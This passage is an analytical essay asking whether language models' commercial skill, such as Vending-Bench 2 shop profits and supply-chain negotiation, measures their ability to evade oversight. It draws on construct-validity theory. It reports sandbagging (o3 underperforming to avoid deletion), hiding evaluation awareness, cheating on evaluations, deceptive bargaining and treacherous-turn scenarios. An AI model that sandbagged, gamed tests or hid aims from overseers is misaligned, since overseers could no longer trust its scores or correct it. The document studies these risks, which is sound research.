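# Does strategic skill in commercial tasks measure the ability to evade AI oversight?

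## What the question asks and how it could be tested

Companies have begun to hand commercial decisions to language models, AI systems that produce text and can act on it when given access to email or ordering software. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes models that negotiate contracts, procure supplies and resolve disputes on behalf of people. This work takes strategic skill, because the model has to plan ahead, guess what the other side knows and decide what to concede. Whether a model would use the same skills to work against the people who supervise it is an open question in AI safety, though it seems plausible. The question matters because results on business tasks are plentiful, while direct measurements of the ability to evade oversight are scarce.

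In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models played buyers in supply-chain negotiations. The supplier could not see the buyer's type, and a buyer of the "high" type had reason to pass for a low one, because a supplier who knew the truth could extract more from it. Over 2,150 negotiations, the most capable models spent an average of 11.1% of their turns on this disguise, compared with 6.9% for a middle tier and 4.5% for the weakest. (A language model did the classifying, so the rates are approximate.) More capable models therefore hid more from the supplier. Oversight of such a buyer would come from the company that owns it, which gives it instructions and reads its reports. The negotiations did not test how well a model could hide an aim from that company if the company would put a stop to it.

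*Commercial strategic skill* is how well a model plans, bargains and competes in business tasks that someone has told it to do. *Oversight evasion ability* is how well a model could, if it tried, pursue an aim its overseers would want to stop while keeping them from noticing or stopping it. An *overseer* is the person, organisation or system that sets a model's task, watches its work and can correct or stop it.

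### When a score measures an ability

Strategic skill in commercial tasks and the ability to evade AI oversight are both what psychologists call constructs, which are abilities or traits that a tester can't observe directly and must infer from scores. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to justify that inference. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given construct.

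Their worked example starts with a test, X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. It isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and an ambitious student would sweat too. Other correlations fit the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, as it should if it measured ambition.

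Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a *nomological network*. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, which specifies what it should correlate with, what it should be independent of, and what should raise or lower it. They held that even a successful construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". When a correlation differs from what was expected, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea of the construct.

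The buying model's record of good deals is evidence that it is skilled at making deals. Treating that record as evidence that the model can also evade oversight requires further predictions, which could turn out to be wrong.

### Two abilities, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between different tests of the same ability. *Discriminant evidence* is low correlation between tests meant for different abilities. They required both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something else. Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each of them correlated at .31 to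 .48 with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness. These results gave little evidence that the social test measured a separate social intelligence.

The other complication is that every score reflects the testing method as well as the ability, so two tests with the same format will tend to agree whatever they test. Separating the two influences requires measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods.

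Suppose fifty models take four tests. Two are long simulations. In the first, the model runs a shop, and its score is its profit. In the second, the model has instructions to pursue a forbidden side task, and its score is how far it gets before a monitor catches it. The other two tests use short written cases, one set about business and one about evasion, and experts grade the model's plans. All the numbers below are invented.

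| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | Correlation if the abilities differ | Correlation if they are one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business simulation, business cases | Ability | .70 | .65 |
| Evasion simulation, evasion cases | Ability | .65 | .65 |
| Business simulation, evasion simulation | Method | .40 | .80 |
| Business cases, evasion cases | Method | .35 | .80 |
| Business simulation, evasion cases | Neither | .20 | .65 |
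| Business cases, evasion simulation | Neither | .20 | .65 |

If the abilities differ, the two business tests should correlate strongly despite their different formats, and so should the two evasion tests, while a business test and an evasion test in different formats should correlate much more weakly. If there is only one ability, the correlations in the bottom two rows should be as high as those in the top two. The middle rows can mislead, because a researcher who had only the two simulations and found a correlation of .40 could not tell whether a common ability or a common format had produced it.

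The low correlations need not be zero, since two abilities can be distinct and still related. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. At a correlation of .20, shop profits would account for 4% of the variation between models in evasion, and at .65 they would account for about 42%. Even at .65, a model that is mediocre at running a shop could easily be good at evasion.

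Besides looking for a correlation, researchers could train a model to bargain and see whether its evasion scores change. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, that is evidence for the test, but if it raises only the scores, that is evidence against it. Improvement on one task from training on another is called transfer, and it would be harder to explain away than a correlation, which might only reflect that some models are better than others at nearly everything.

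### How AI tests fare by this standard

No published study appears to have filled in a table like this one for business skill and evasion. That is less surprising given how AI researchers usually build tests. For the Oxford-led review *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Some 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which may have been in a model's training data. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either.

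Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should set out the nomological network before they build the benchmark. On one rival view, a test is valid only if the construct really exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores, which is a strong claim to make about "reasoning" in a language model. Another view requires only adequate support for a particular use of the scores, so it gives little help in working out what the construct is. A network avoids the claim that the construct exists inside the model but still gives the term meaning, because researchers must say in advance which scores should go together. If the data then disagree with the theory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. For the present question, the advice is to write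 down what evasion ability should and should not correlate with before anyone looks at a shop's profits.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same capability did. For many safety benchmarks, by contrast, tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. A high correlation between a business test and an evasion test would therefore be weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because capability tests tend to correlate anyway. Since safety tests often agree weakly even with each other, a low correlation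 might only mean that the evasion test was poor.

There is some good convergent evidence on the business side. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, and had twelve models play over 40,000 matches on fifty of them. They then tried ten models on six other games, including a market and a negotiation. The models ranked almost the same as before, with a rank correlation of .95. The correlation was still .90 after they controlled for general capability, as measured by a leaderboard, though with so few models the uncertainty interval runs from .34 to 1. This looks like a real strategic skill that is more than general competence. However, the same software produced all the games, so the methods differed less than Campbell and Fiske recommended, and no game included an overseer. The study bears on only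 the top row of the six in the invented table.

### Unable or unwilling

Most of the practical difficulty comes from the words "if it tried" at the end of the definition of oversight evasion ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays a similarly worded philosophical account, in which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A buying model that never misleads anyone may be bad at misleading, or it may be good at it but not inclined to do it. Its transcripts could look the same in both cases.

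Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the usual model of test scores, the probability of success on a task is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* how sharply the task separates strong from weak, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity is different, because a test-taker can have too much of it as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

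P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, *A* is a scaling factor, and success is likely only when θ lies between the lower limit *b*ₗ and the upper limit *b*ᵤ. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both choose wrongly even if they can do the arithmetic. Across several families of models, ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. None of the four propensities tested was deceptiveness, but the same reasoning applies to running a shop. Profit depends both on how well a model can bargain and on how it is disposed to treat a supplier, so two equally skilled models can earn different amounts.

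Telling a model to do its best at evasion may not show how well it can evade oversight, because models can hold back, a behaviour known as sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry exam with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

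*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects that in the paper that coined the term, researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers in certain cases, and that in another study they told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Such setups are poor evidence of what models do unprompted. But the objection matters little for a question about ability, because they still show that a model can underperform. A low score therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. The error is also unlikely to be random, since the models best able to fake a low score convincingly may well be the ones with the most evasion ability to hide. They have much less reason to hold back when running a shop, so the correlation between business and evasion scores could come out too low even if a single ability lay behind both.

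Scores can also overstate a model's skill. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from the UK's AISI, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have a skill it never used, and this can happen in a simulated shop as in any other test.

The evidence on evasion is therefore rather thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape control, in models released up to mid-2025. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but they rated it only "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. No study was strong enough to establish that any of the properties was present, and none scored high on whether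 its findings would hold in real use.

### The early-warning claim

The question matters in practice because some participants in the debate over AI risk argue that ordinary commercial use would give the first warning of a dangerous level of strategic ability. On this view, a model able to outwit its overseers would already have been outwitting suppliers and competitors, and people would have noticed the money it made. This warning would work only if commercial skill and evasion ability are the same or closely tied, businesses give models tasks hard enough to bring the skill out, and the skill becomes conspicuous in business before it is sufficient against overseers. The last condition could fail even if there is only one ability, for instance if overseers are easier to fool than competitors. At present, formal warnings come from tests built for the purpose. The *International AI Safety Report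 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers either saw new models trigger early-warning alerts or could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous thresholds crossed. Relying on events after release is riskier. Uuk and colleagues note that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect, trace to their cause or recover from.

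## Arguments for one ability and for two

Whether commercial skill and evasion ability go together depends partly on what the two tasks require. Suppose the buying model from the supply-chain negotiations steers orders towards one supplier for reasons of its own, and the company would stop this if it knew.

### The two tasks, part by part

Commercial strategy and evading oversight require many of the same skills. To buy well, a model must plan over months, since a concession today affects next season's price. It must predict how the supplier will respond, choose what to reveal about its own needs, and build up money, stock and goodwill to use later. To secretly favour a supplier, the model would also need to plan far ahead, predict how the company would react, choose what to reveal, and have enough money or authority to place the orders.

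The company, however, is in a much stronger position than a supplier, who sees only what the buyer sends. The company wrote the buyer's instructions, chose its tools and can read its records, and the developer may also be able to examine the model's internal workings. The buyer also has more to hide from its company if it is working against it, because it must conceal its aim, whereas every supplier already knows that it wants a low price and is unaware only of the most it would pay.

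In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a survey of deception by language models, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction. They sort deception into seven categories by what the model misrepresents. Five of these, including facts about the world, cover both accidental and purposeful deception. The other two, future commitments and stated objectives, apply only to a model pursuing a goal. A buyer that makes an empty threat to walk away misrepresents a commitment, while one that works against its company misrepresents its objectives. But Shi and colleagues took their categories from patterns in existing research, so the categories can't show whether a single ability underlies them.

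A buyer that loses a deal can try again the next day, and it finds out how each attempt went. A company that catches its model working against it may retrain the model or switch it off, so one failure could end the attempt, and the model has little chance to practise. Businesses face milder versions of these obstacles, since they have auditors and a supplier caught in a fraud may never find another customer. Most of the differences are matters of degree, but they all make evading oversight harder, and an ordinary negotiation has no real counterpart to the overseer's control over the whole setting.

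### The case for one ability

The best-known argument that ordinary work calls for dangerous abilities comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith defines *agentic planning* as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. A planner has *strategic awareness* if those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

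Carlsmith expects both planning and strategic awareness to be useful in business. Creating and selling a profitable product requires choosing actions by their likely results, as do smaller jobs such as allocating resources or dealing with stakeholders. Strategic awareness is close to a basic understanding of what is going on and who can do what. It would be hard to build a buying model that understands its suppliers but not its own company, since a useful buyer has to know who approves a large order and what they will want to see first.

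The way developers train models supports the same conclusion. Many useful tasks have little training data, so it may be most efficient to train one system to understand the world broadly and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith adds that training a model on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the model from understanding its own situation. *Truth and Advantage*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more strongly that, because truths are connected, a capable system that can't reach an insight one way will find another. The essay then considers a fallback in which the system knows the truth but never takes advantage of it. This fallback concerns propensity, and relying on it means accepting that the system will have the ability.

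Shi and colleagues reach a related conclusion from studying deception. They argue that when a model misleads people as a side effect of its training, for instance by inventing a citation, the training data limit how far it can mislead them, but when it does so to reach a goal, the only limit is its capability. If so, any general improvement a developer makes to a model for commercial reasons would also make it better at evading oversight.

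These arguments show that the two tasks require some of the same abilities, but not that a score on one measures the other. Carlsmith was asking what companies would have reason to build, and was cautious even about that. In Carlsmith's view, claims that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record. For example, the self-driving cars of the time managed without much of the broad understanding of the world that people might have expected driving to require. An AI could likewise run a shop profitably with a few good pricing habits.

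Carlsmith also imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. Together they plan strategically, although none of them has to do so alone. The profits here would provide some evidence about the combination but rather little about any one model in it. A good mark for a written business plan would provide even less, because Carlsmith does not count a system that merely writes plans as an agentic planner.

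### The case for two

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats several of the relevant abilities separately. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Economic productivity would earn it money, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals and overcome opposition. The summary puts escape from human control under social manipulation and hacking instead. The remaining two are technology research and the ability of an AI to improve its own intelligence. AI systems might differ greatly in which of the six they are good at.

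The list is weaker evidence for two abilities than it seems, because Bostrom sorted the powers by purpose, and one ability can serve several purposes. He also defined a superpower as substantially exceeding the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is far above the level of a model that buys supplies. In the same chapter, he allows that one narrow skill could produce others, as when an AI that is good at AI research builds its own social skills. The reading group's notes raise, but don't answer, the empirical question of whether agents could turn out to be good at predicting economies but not astronomical events.

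Commercial training gives a more concrete reason to expect a gap between strategic skill in commercial tasks and the ability to evade oversight. Developers adjust their models using human ratings, and Shi and colleagues note that this has rewarded agreement with the user over accuracy. Businesses also want systems whose work they can follow. A model trained this way may concede too readily when it bargains, and it gets no obvious practice in hiding an aim from the company it works for.

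But a model can agree with its raters without being honest, and one that learns what pleases them has learned something about overseers. Shi and colleagues point out that habitual flattery would look the same from outside as strategic flattery. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* goes much further with a thought experiment about a model called Alex that understands how its developer trains it. While people are in control, Alex earns the most reward by deliberately appearing safe at all times. If training did work this way, it could produce a model that was poor at bargaining but good at satisfying its overseers. The two abilities would then be distinct, and business results would understate the one that matters for safety.

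The lack of practice at evading oversight doesn't clearly favour either side. It suggests two abilities because a model could learn to trade profitably through thousands of repetitions, and routines learned that way would be little help against an overseer it can test only once. But Carlsmith thinks planning is especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error. We might therefore learn more about evasion from a business test unfamiliar enough to require real planning than from years of profit in a market the model already knew.

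### A shared base

A middle view is that commercial strategy and evading oversight both depend on planning and predicting other agents, but that evasion also requires other abilities, such as understanding how supervision works and being consistent enough to keep an aim hidden for a long time. An embezzler, for example, has to understand the books as well as an accountant does, and also has to know what the auditors look at.

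This seems the most plausible of the three views on the arguments alone. It accounts for the overlap that Carlsmith describes without assuming that a good negotiator can also fool a company that reads its records. It also implies that a model without the base should fail at both tasks, while a model with it should do well in business but could be anywhere from poor to excellent at evasion. Weak business results would then be somewhat reassuring, but strong ones would not show how well a model can evade oversight.

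### Proving themselves in minor tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives a reason to expect problems to appear early, whether strategic skill and the ability to evade oversight are one ability or two. They argue that because of how organisations adopt technology, a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

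The robot's behavior is easy to detect because it hides nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor separately consider a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that advances in AI improve both deception and its detection, and that defenders can examine the system's internals, although how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in the research. They also expect financial controls and safety regulations to remain in place around important decisions.

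*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021), which predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes Bostrom's objection to testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. Friendly and unfriendly systems would both have reason to behave well there, so good behaviour doesn't tell them apart. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have an aim their overseers would stop. Half of these are clumsy and have a one-in-five chance of giving themselves away in each minor task. The other half behave perfectly until the stakes are high. If a model completes twenty minor tasks without an incident, the chance that it has such an aim falls from 10% to 5.3%, because nearly all the clumsy models would have given themselves away by then. Hundreds more clean tasks would leave it at 5.3%. The trials that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore useful for catching clumsy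 models, but they miss the kind that Bostrom was worried about.

Muehlhauser adds a real case from research on simulated organisms. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to behave differently in the test and kept speeding up outside it. Ofria changed the test, but some still got through. He succeeded only when he tracked replication along each line of descent. The organisms had no plans or strategic skill. Their behavior came from selection over many generations, so a system can get past its tests without the ability that either side of this debate has in mind. However, the organisms had an enormous number of attempts, which a model facing an overseer would mostly lack.

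AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, doubts that the trials will happen. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. It agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a much more capable opponent. To illustrate this, it borrows a computer scientist's joke that a good password is enough against ordinary attackers and nothing is enough against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security but still worry about whether their staff are loyal.

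Much of this dispute depends on whether overseers can keep pace with AI. Evasion ability is relative to an overseer, so better monitoring would lower it without changing the model or its profits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people assisted by AI to stay ahead, partly because they doubt that AI will ever be meaningfully more capable than such people. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass them within years. Business results could help settle how capable the models are, but they would provide little evidence about the quality of oversight.

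### From distinct abilities to little warning

Business results could give warning of a growing ability to evade oversight even if commercial skill and evasion are distinct abilities, because both can grow from a common cause. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age, so a stranger could make a fair guess at a child's vocabulary from the child's shoe size. If larger and better training runs improve both bargaining and evasion, rising profits could likewise indicate rising evasion ability. The guess would go wrong once something affected only one of the abilities, such as special training for commerce or a developer's effort to make its assistant more agreeable.

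Other tests could also give the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers already check powerful models for deception as a standard part of safety evaluation. In the review by Uuk and colleagues, observing whether models deceived produced more robust evidence than testing what models know about themselves, which may only pick up memorised text. But the available tests cover some kinds of deception much better than others. All 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed cover outright falsehoods, but only nine cover omissions and three touch on statements that are true but misleading, which may be the hardest kind of deception to catch.

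It is also hard to check whether such tests work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is hard to see how researchers could show that a detector would catch strategic deception without examples they are reasonably confident are genuine. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible research may never be able to make tests for the most dangerous properties fully realistic. Other tests therefore weaken the argument that, if the two abilities are distinct, there would be little warning that an AI can evade oversight, but they don't remove that concern.

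Even if commercial strategy and evading oversight drew on a single ability, business results would not guarantee a warning. They could show what a model was able to do, but they might not reflect a change in what it tends to do. If an update gave the buying model a new aim without changing its skill, the model could keep getting the same prices.

A model's behaviour could also change suddenly while its ability grew smoothly. Suppose a model has an aim its overseers would stop it from pursuing, and it judges that being caught would be nine times as bad as success would be good. It would then gain on average by acting on the aim only if its chance of success were above 90%, so it would comply at 89% and act at 91%. Its profits might rise only slightly between those two points, giving no warning that its behaviour was about to change. Bostrom calls this kind of change a *treacherous turn*. A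 company that knew the two abilities were the same could at least see the model's ability approaching a dangerous level, but it would need another way to learn the model's aims.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about data that researchers could collect.

| View | Ranking of models | Transfer from business training | Correlation once general ability is removed |
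|---|---|---|---|
| One strategic ability | Nearly the same order on both tasks | Evasion scores rise along with business scores | Clearly positive |
| Two abilities | Similar only because generally capable models do better at both | Little or none | Near zero |
| Shared base with a separate part | Weak business models evade poorly, strong ones vary widely | Some, mostly in models that lacked the base | Positive but smaller |

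The last column needs some arithmetic. Let *g* be a model's general ability and *s* a strategic skill that is separate from it, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that business scores *B* and evasion scores *E*, scaled in the same way, follow

*B* = 0.8*g* + 0.4*s* + *u*

*E* = 0.6*g* + 0.5*s* + *v*

where *u* and *v* are whatever is specific to each test, and all four ingredients are independent of one another. The correlation between the scores is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Removing *g* leaves a shared part of 0.20, while the variance left in the two scores is 0.36 and 0.64. The remaining correlation is 0.20 / √(0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.42. If evasion didn't draw on *s* at all, the first correlation would still be 0.48, but the second would be zero. With only a few dozen models, 0.48 and 0.68 would be hard to tell apart, which is why the correlation after removing general ability is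 the more useful of the two.

A result of zero would still be consistent with one version of the single-ability view, in which the ability behind both tasks is general ability itself. Controlling for it would then remove the whole connection between the tasks, even though the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. The *GENSTRAT* games in the previous section suggest that there is a strategic skill beyond general ability, at least when no overseer is involved.

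Training a model to bargain might leave its evasion scores unchanged even if a single ability underlies both tasks, because the training could raise its profits just by making it less willing to concede, without making it more skilled. If the training does not improve evasion, that counts against the single-ability view only if the training demonstrably made the model better at planning or at predicting the other side.

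## Vending-Bench 2: what the profit of a simulated shop measures

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as it can. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on long tasks with little human help, built the simulation. To earn money, the model has to find suppliers, bargain with them and notice when one is cheating, so its profit looks like a reasonable measure of commercial strategic skill.

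Andon Labs' introduction to the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes it as measuring the ability to stay coherent and manage a business successfully over a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, likewise describes it as a test of reliability over long tasks. Reading the balance as a measure of strategy goes beyond both descriptions, so it needs the sort of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

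### How the simulated year works

The model starts with $500, a set of tools and written instructions. In the instructions, it is Charles Paxton, an AI agent who works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and looks after one machine in San Francisco. The instructions also state that the model will get no further help from the company and that only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts, so it gains nothing from stock it hasn't sold by then.

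The model searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask about prices. Replies arrive overnight. The goods it orders arrive at a storage room, and the model has to move them into the vending machine and set a price for each product. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the model must collect cash from the machine. It can keep notes and set reminders.

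The machine costs $2 a day, or $730 over the year. The fee alone would use up the starting money in 250 days, and a model that fails to pay it for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

Andon Labs added to this version some of the problems it had met while running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, a supplier the model relies on can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

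One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). According to a slide from a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the test takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical programming benchmarks and 30 for some tests of web browsing. A model that handles single negotiations well might still do badly because it loses track of its business over such a long run.

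### The balances

In late September 2026 the leaderboard covered 63 models, most with five runs each. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) added three more, with six runs each. The newest figures come from a Chinese news item of 15 November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first. The table combines these three sources and leaves out some models. A dash marks a balance reported without a margin.

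| Model | Average final balance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
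| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | ± $787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

With so few runs, many of these rankings are close to ties. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7. If the margins are standard errors, the uncertainty in that difference is √(2,094² + 1,181²), or about $2,400. If they are standard deviations across five runs, it is still over $1,000. Either way, we can't tell which of the two runs the shop better. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much more reliable, and so is the failure of Grok 4.3, which finished with $35.

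The leading models also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what Gemini 4 Carbon earns. The estimate is not based on results from people taking the test. Scores have risen quickly with each generation of models, which creates a statistical problem that a later section discusses.

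According to Andon Labs, the best models all keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get their goods at low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Getting low prices is better evidence of strategy than steady tool use, which is closer to stamina.

There is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on models playing alone. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. When Andon Labs ran four such games with the three new models, GPT-6 Sol came first, as it had when playing alone, with an average of $10,530. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished within $200 of each other, although Grok had led by $1,300 in the solo runs. But the arena is a version of the same simulation, so the agreement could be partly due to the shared method, the problem that Campbell and Fiske worried about.

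### Capable models with modest profits

Anthropic's Fable models have disappointed three times in a row, though they should be near the top if profit mainly reflected general ability. Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in a chart from the AI Engineer talk. Ethical restraint does not seem to be the reason, since Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive bargaining. Fable 5.1 later made $5,422, about a third of what GPT-6 Astra made, although MindStudio, a software company, puts the two at roughly the same level on coding tests.

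Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the clearest case of a model that ranks much higher on general benchmarks than on Vending-Bench 2. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the model leads two indexes that combine many benchmarks. It scores 173.4 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of second-place Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8, and has a clear lead on Artificial Analysis's. On Vending-Bench 2 it came twelfth, with 58% of Carbon's balance.

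Andon Labs, quoted by thezvi, gives several reasons. Fable 5.2 placed small orders, so it missed the bulk discounts, and it paid 40% more for its goods. It also struggled with memory. It recognized the test because it had read the paper on Vending-Bench. 新智元 quotes it recalling that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. The model suspected that a supplier's collapse and customer complaints had been arranged as tests, and it considered whether the businesses it dealt with were fake.

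Some of this suspicion was justified, since the test does contain dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But it is hard to know how much suspicion should affect an order. Suppose a wholesaler offers $1,000 worth of goods for $800 if the model pays in advance, and the model could instead buy the same goods at full price in small, safe lots. The large order saves $200 if the wholesaler is honest and loses $800 if not, so it is worth placing whenever the chance of fraud is below 20%. One model might put that chance at 5% and accept, while another puts it at 30% and refuses. Even if both were equally good at planning and bargaining, the second would make less money over a year.

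The low balance may therefore reflect what Fable 5.2 believed about its situation as much as a lack of skill, though Andon Labs says caution explains only part of it. Critics quoted by thezvi go further and blame the instructions, which tell the model that only its balance counts. But Andon Labs also publishes accounts of misbehaviour, and Fable 5.2 knew this, so it may have been trying to look good as well as make money. If so, it could have earned more than its balance suggests.

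A small experiment in another setting makes this more plausible. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and cheating on a task is very different from ordering drinks. Still, the findings suggest that Fable 5.2's conduct depends on whether it thinks it is being assessed, and it was sure that it was being assessed on Vending-Bench.

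Mowshowitz also questions the bargaining. If one model can pay 40% more than another for the same goods, negotiation in the simulation may work in odd ways, and part of the skill would be discovering them. To that extent, profit would measure how well a model works out this particular simulation. But real buyers also pay very different prices for the same goods, so the price gap alone doesn't show that the simulated negotiation is odd.

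### Why Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7

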